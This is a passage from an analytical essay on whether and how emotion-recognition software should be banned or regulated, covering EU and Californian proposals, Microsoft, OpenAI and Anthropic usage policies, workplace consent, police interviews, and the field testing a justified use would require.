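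### How wide a ban?

While the AI Act was still a draft, the EDPB, which represents national data protection regulators, and the EDPS, which oversees the EU's own institutions, proposed a general ban on inferring emotions. Their Joint Opinion 5/2021 (EDPB and EDPS, 2021) called the practice "highly undesirable" and allowed exceptions only for specific health or research purposes, such as care for patients who need it. It also proposed banning systems "whose scientific validity is not proven", and gave the polygraph as an example. Vendors could have avoided this second ban by proving a product's scientific validity, but the ban on inferring emotions would still have applied. Lawmakers adopted neither ban in that form.

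ARTICLE 19 went further and urged governments to ban the development, sale, export and use of the technology. Its study did not examine medical uses in depth, so it is weak support for banning those. EDRi, the digital rights network, similarly argued in its *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021) that emotion recognition has flaws that "no amount of improvements to accuracy or performance can ever fix". The ban it drafted has no exception for health or research. It also covers inferring "preferences" and "intentions", so read literally it would outlaw film recommendations as well as a hospital's depression screening. Better drafting could exclude film recommendations, but depression screening is a harder problem because a patient who asks a doctor for help wants somebody to find out how they feel.

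Marda and Jakubowska, who worked for ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, say that these systems "by definition, will never do what they claim to do" and that they would violate human dignity even if they worked. The first claim goes too far, since studies have found a weak link between faces and feelings, but the dignity argument doesn't depend on it. They add that people have no way to disprove a system's result about them. Greater accuracy would make this worse for the few people still misjudged, because others would be less likely to believe them.

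Others would ban the technology only in certain settings. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the main reason for the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education is the imbalance of power. If so, it is hard to see why the ban doesn't also cover borders, since an asylum seeker can't choose another border the way an employee can look for another job. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) criticises the law for still permitting emotion recognition against "people on the move". Governments can fairly reply that they have security duties a call centre does not. But police usually need grounds for suspicion, and often a judge's permission, to search a home, while scoring every traveller with a detector requires neither.

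A third group would allow the technology under conditions. In 2021 Desmond Ong, a researcher in affective computing, the field that builds emotion-reading software, proposed that developers should have to prove that a system works and brings a benefit, and that the organisations using it should be responsible for the data and the decisions. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wanted to ban the use of biometrics to estimate health or age unless the law contained safeguards against discrimination, according to Biometric Update's *Council of Europe warns against biometrics-based emotion recognition*.

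In opposing California's AB 1883, a coalition including TechNet and the California Grocers Association also asked the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for limits on how employers use the tools and when they can act against a worker. The coalition said a blanket ban would prohibit legitimate uses such as detecting calls for help. An article on the Genetic Literacy Project's site, *EU poised to crack down on AI ‘emotion recognition’ capability, fearing abuse* (2023), called most of the criticism misguided because it ignores the potential benefits. Potential benefits are a good reason to run a trial, but they don't show that a product should go on sale.

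### Rules that developers set for themselves

In June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering new customers the feature of its Face service that was meant to infer emotions, and gave existing customers another year. Face was one of the two services in which Rhue had found racial bias. Microsoft explained in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that there was no agreed definition of "emotions" and that the link between facial expression and emotion did not generalise across regions and groups. Better science could resolve both problems, but not the other two Microsoft cited, which were privacy and the risk that customers would use the results to stereotype people or deny them services.

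Microsoft kept the same technology for Seeing AI, its app for blind people. This makes sense if the purpose matters more than the accuracy. A blind man who wants to know whether his friend is smiling is asking for information a sighted person would already have, and he has no power over the friend's job.

Microsoft's withdrawal applied only to its Face service, according to the Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*. For other systems, Microsoft promised to assess validity "upfront" itself, according to the company statement reproduced in Sixteen:Nine's *Microsoft’s Azure Face AI Platform Phasing Out Emotion, Identity Measurements*. A version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* separately barred customers from inferring emotional states from faces or speech patterns.

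OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit inferring a person's emotions at work or in education "except when necessary for medical or safety reasons". The company's help page *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists the same practice, so OpenAI seems to have extended a European rule to its customers everywhere. OpenAI's rule doesn't mention biometric data, which makes it wider than the European one in that respect. An American employer that used OpenAI's models to look for burnout in staff emails would probably break OpenAI's rule, although the EU's ban would not cover the emails.

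OpenAI also requires human review of high-stakes actions in areas such as employment, insurance, migration and policing, and law enforcement uses need OpenAI's approval. But it can grant exceptions to particular partners and rewrite the policy, as it did in October 2026. It also can't enforce the policy on people who run its open models on their own computers. Ishikawa and Duke's depression detector used one of these models, gpt-oss-120b.

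Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, bars customers from tracking a person's emotional state "without their consent", according to a section of its policy quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*. The article reports that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by the restrictions, which suggests that a developer's rules can have some effect. How much the consent rule protects a worker depends on what counts as consent.

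### Privacy and consent

An agent can partly control what she shows her manager. She can keep her voice steady on a bad day, and ARTICLE 19 argues that freedom of expression includes this freedom not to express oneself. Defenders of monitoring can say that a manager already sees her face and hears her voice, but an accurate enough detector would remove her choice about what to show and keep a record of the result. The law may not protect that record very well, since emotion data does not always count as personal data in the EU, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy*.

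Privacy can still give way to other interests. Few people object to airlines requiring pilots to have medical examinations, in which a doctor looks for a limited set of conditions that could kill passengers. An employer has no comparable reason to find out which of its accountants are unhappy.

Letting workers choose whether to be scored would not fully protect them. Roemmich and colleagues heard that some feel they have to sign to keep their jobs, but even if the employer put no pressure on anyone, refusing to be scored by an accurate detector could suggest to a manager that a worker is distressed. Suppose that 20 of 100 employees are distressed and the company invites everybody to share their scores. Of the 80 who are not distressed, 70 agree because they have nothing to hide. None of the distressed employees agree. Of the 30 people who refused, 20 are therefore distressed, or 67%, compared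 with 20% of the whole staff.

Refusing a test looks more suspicious as accuracy improves, because contented workers have less reason to fear a false flag and more of them will agree to it. A less accurate system can have a similar effect if managers believe in it. When Harrow council estimated its savings from voice analysis, it treated every benefit claimant who refused the test as a would-be cheat. Consent therefore protects people only if the employer never learns who refused, for example because the scores go to the worker alone.

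In a police interview, consent also involves the right to silence, because a suspect can refuse to answer but can't stop his face from moving when he hears a name. ARTICLE 19 found a 2014 paper from a Chinese police university that recommended watching for tiny facial movements because suspects were refusing to answer questions. Officers would mention people and objects connected with the crime and treat a reaction as a clue.

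An emotion detector that scores a suspect's reactions to questions would undermine the right to silence more if it were accurate. One could argue that a facial reaction is physical evidence, like the fingerprints and blood that police already take without consent. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the US Supreme Court allowed a compulsory blood test on these grounds, but the majority added that a lie detector, which measures bodily changes during questioning, may really draw out something like testimony. Scoring a suspect's reaction to a question looks much closer to a lie detector test than to a blood test.

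### Danger, and the people who already judge faces

The best reason to want an accurate detector is the duty to help people in danger. This reason is strongest on an emergency line, where callers have asked for help and would normally want the dispatcher to know how frightened they are. The privacy objection nearly disappears there, and the remaining question is whether the score puts the right people at the front of the queue.

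Vendors extend the same argument to surveillance of everybody. A security guard stabbed 41 people in the Chinese region of Guangxi in June 2020, and Chen, of the emotion recognition company Taigusys, said that technology could have prevented it, according to the Taipei Times (2021). Suppose one guard in a million would commit such an attack, and a detector wrongly flagged only one innocent guard in a thousand, far better than any distress detector has managed. It would flag about 1,000 innocent guards for each attacker. Those guards might also be angry or miserable, so the detector could be right about their emotions and still be no use in judging the danger.

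Some of the industry's other safety cases don't require inferring emotion. For example, a microphone can detect a shout or the word "help" without estimating how the speaker feels. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported AB 1883, told the Californian committee that other methods could work equally well in all such cases. That claim is too broad, but an employer who wants an exception should have to show why other methods fail.

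A system allowed under a safety exception can also be put to other uses. According to ARTICLE 19, the insurer Ping An had a system that monitored drivers' emotions to prevent accidents, and by late 2019 it was demonstrating how the readings could feed into insurance assessments. A driver might welcome a safety alarm but not want the readings behind it to raise his premium.

Another defence of the technology is that people already judge faces, and do it badly. Roberts's police call takers barely did better than guessing. Software can also be rerun with the worker's race changed to test for discrimination, which nobody can do with a manager's judgement. ARTICLE 19 replies that emotion recognition is likely to be more discriminatory than people are, but it offers no direct comparison.

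A better reply is that the software rarely replaces the person deciding. The manager still sees the worker's face, and may pick up the software's bias on top of their own, as participants did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment. Decisions that don't depend on anyone's face avoid the problem. An employer can ask every applicant the same questions and mark the answers from a transcript, and a border officer can check the documents.

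### What a justified use would have to prove

The privacy objection does not rule out some uses, including emergency calls and tools that report only to the person they monitor. Developers would still need to show that the scores are accurate in actual use, not just on a research dataset.

They would first need field data from the people the system will score. This takes more people than it might seem. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points either way, with the usual 95% confidence, a tester needs about 62 distressed people:

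1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 61.5

In a workforce where 2% are distressed, that means interviewing about 3,100 workers. The tester would need about 31,000 to get an equally precise figure for a group that makes up a tenth of the staff, such as people with a particular accent. Most employers could not do this alone, so vendors would have to pool results from many customers. If a vendor has tested too few people, its claim that error rates are equal for all groups means very little.

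The ground truth must not be another observer's impression of the same recording. The best available option for distress is probably a confidential interview, where the interviewer doesn't know the score and the employer doesn't see the answers. People who expect their manager to read their answers will hide the same things from the interviewer that they hide from the software.

The developer should then compare the score with asking people directly. Suppose that 140 of the 200 distressed workers in the company of 10,000 described earlier disclose their distress when asked confidentially. The software, with its sensitivity and specificity of 80%, might find 48 of the remaining 60. It would also wrongly flag 1,960 workers who were not distressed, about 41 for each extra person it found. The estimate of 48 is probably too high, because people who hide their distress from a questionnaire may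 also hide it in their voices.

If people are willing to say how they feel, asking them costs less than using distress-detection software and usually works better. The software adds the most when people would rather not say, which is also when the privacy objection is strongest. The exceptions are people who can't answer, such as a caller who is unable to speak freely, and people who want a tool to notice distress they might miss in themselves.

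A justified use also needs a stopping rule, written before anybody has money or a reputation at stake. The rule could set a minimum share of correct flags and a maximum gap between groups. It could also end the programme on a fixed date unless a new test shows that it still works, since people learn to mask their distress. The US airport programme SPOT had no such rule and ran for years although nobody had shown that it beat random selection.

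Someone other than the vendor should decide whether a product passes assessment. The EDPB and EDPS wanted outside assessment before sale to be the general rule for high-risk systems, and EDRi objected that the draft Act let most providers assess themselves despite their financial interest in the result.

No distress product described in the research and marketing of 2025 and 2026 appears to have met this standard. TRIDENT has had no field trial, and the makers of INTU-AI and Behavioral Signals have not shown that they checked their scores against an independent ground truth. A depression model tested on an insurer's recorded calls comes closer, but researchers judged it by how well it matched the callers' own questionnaire answers, so the study could not show that the software was better than asking the callers.

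Fatigue alarms for drivers come closest to an acceptable use, although they don't measure distress. Their accuracy can be checked without relying on observers' judgments, and a driver who is falling asleep can't reliably say so. A buyer would still need separate error rates for drivers whose eyes the camera may misread.
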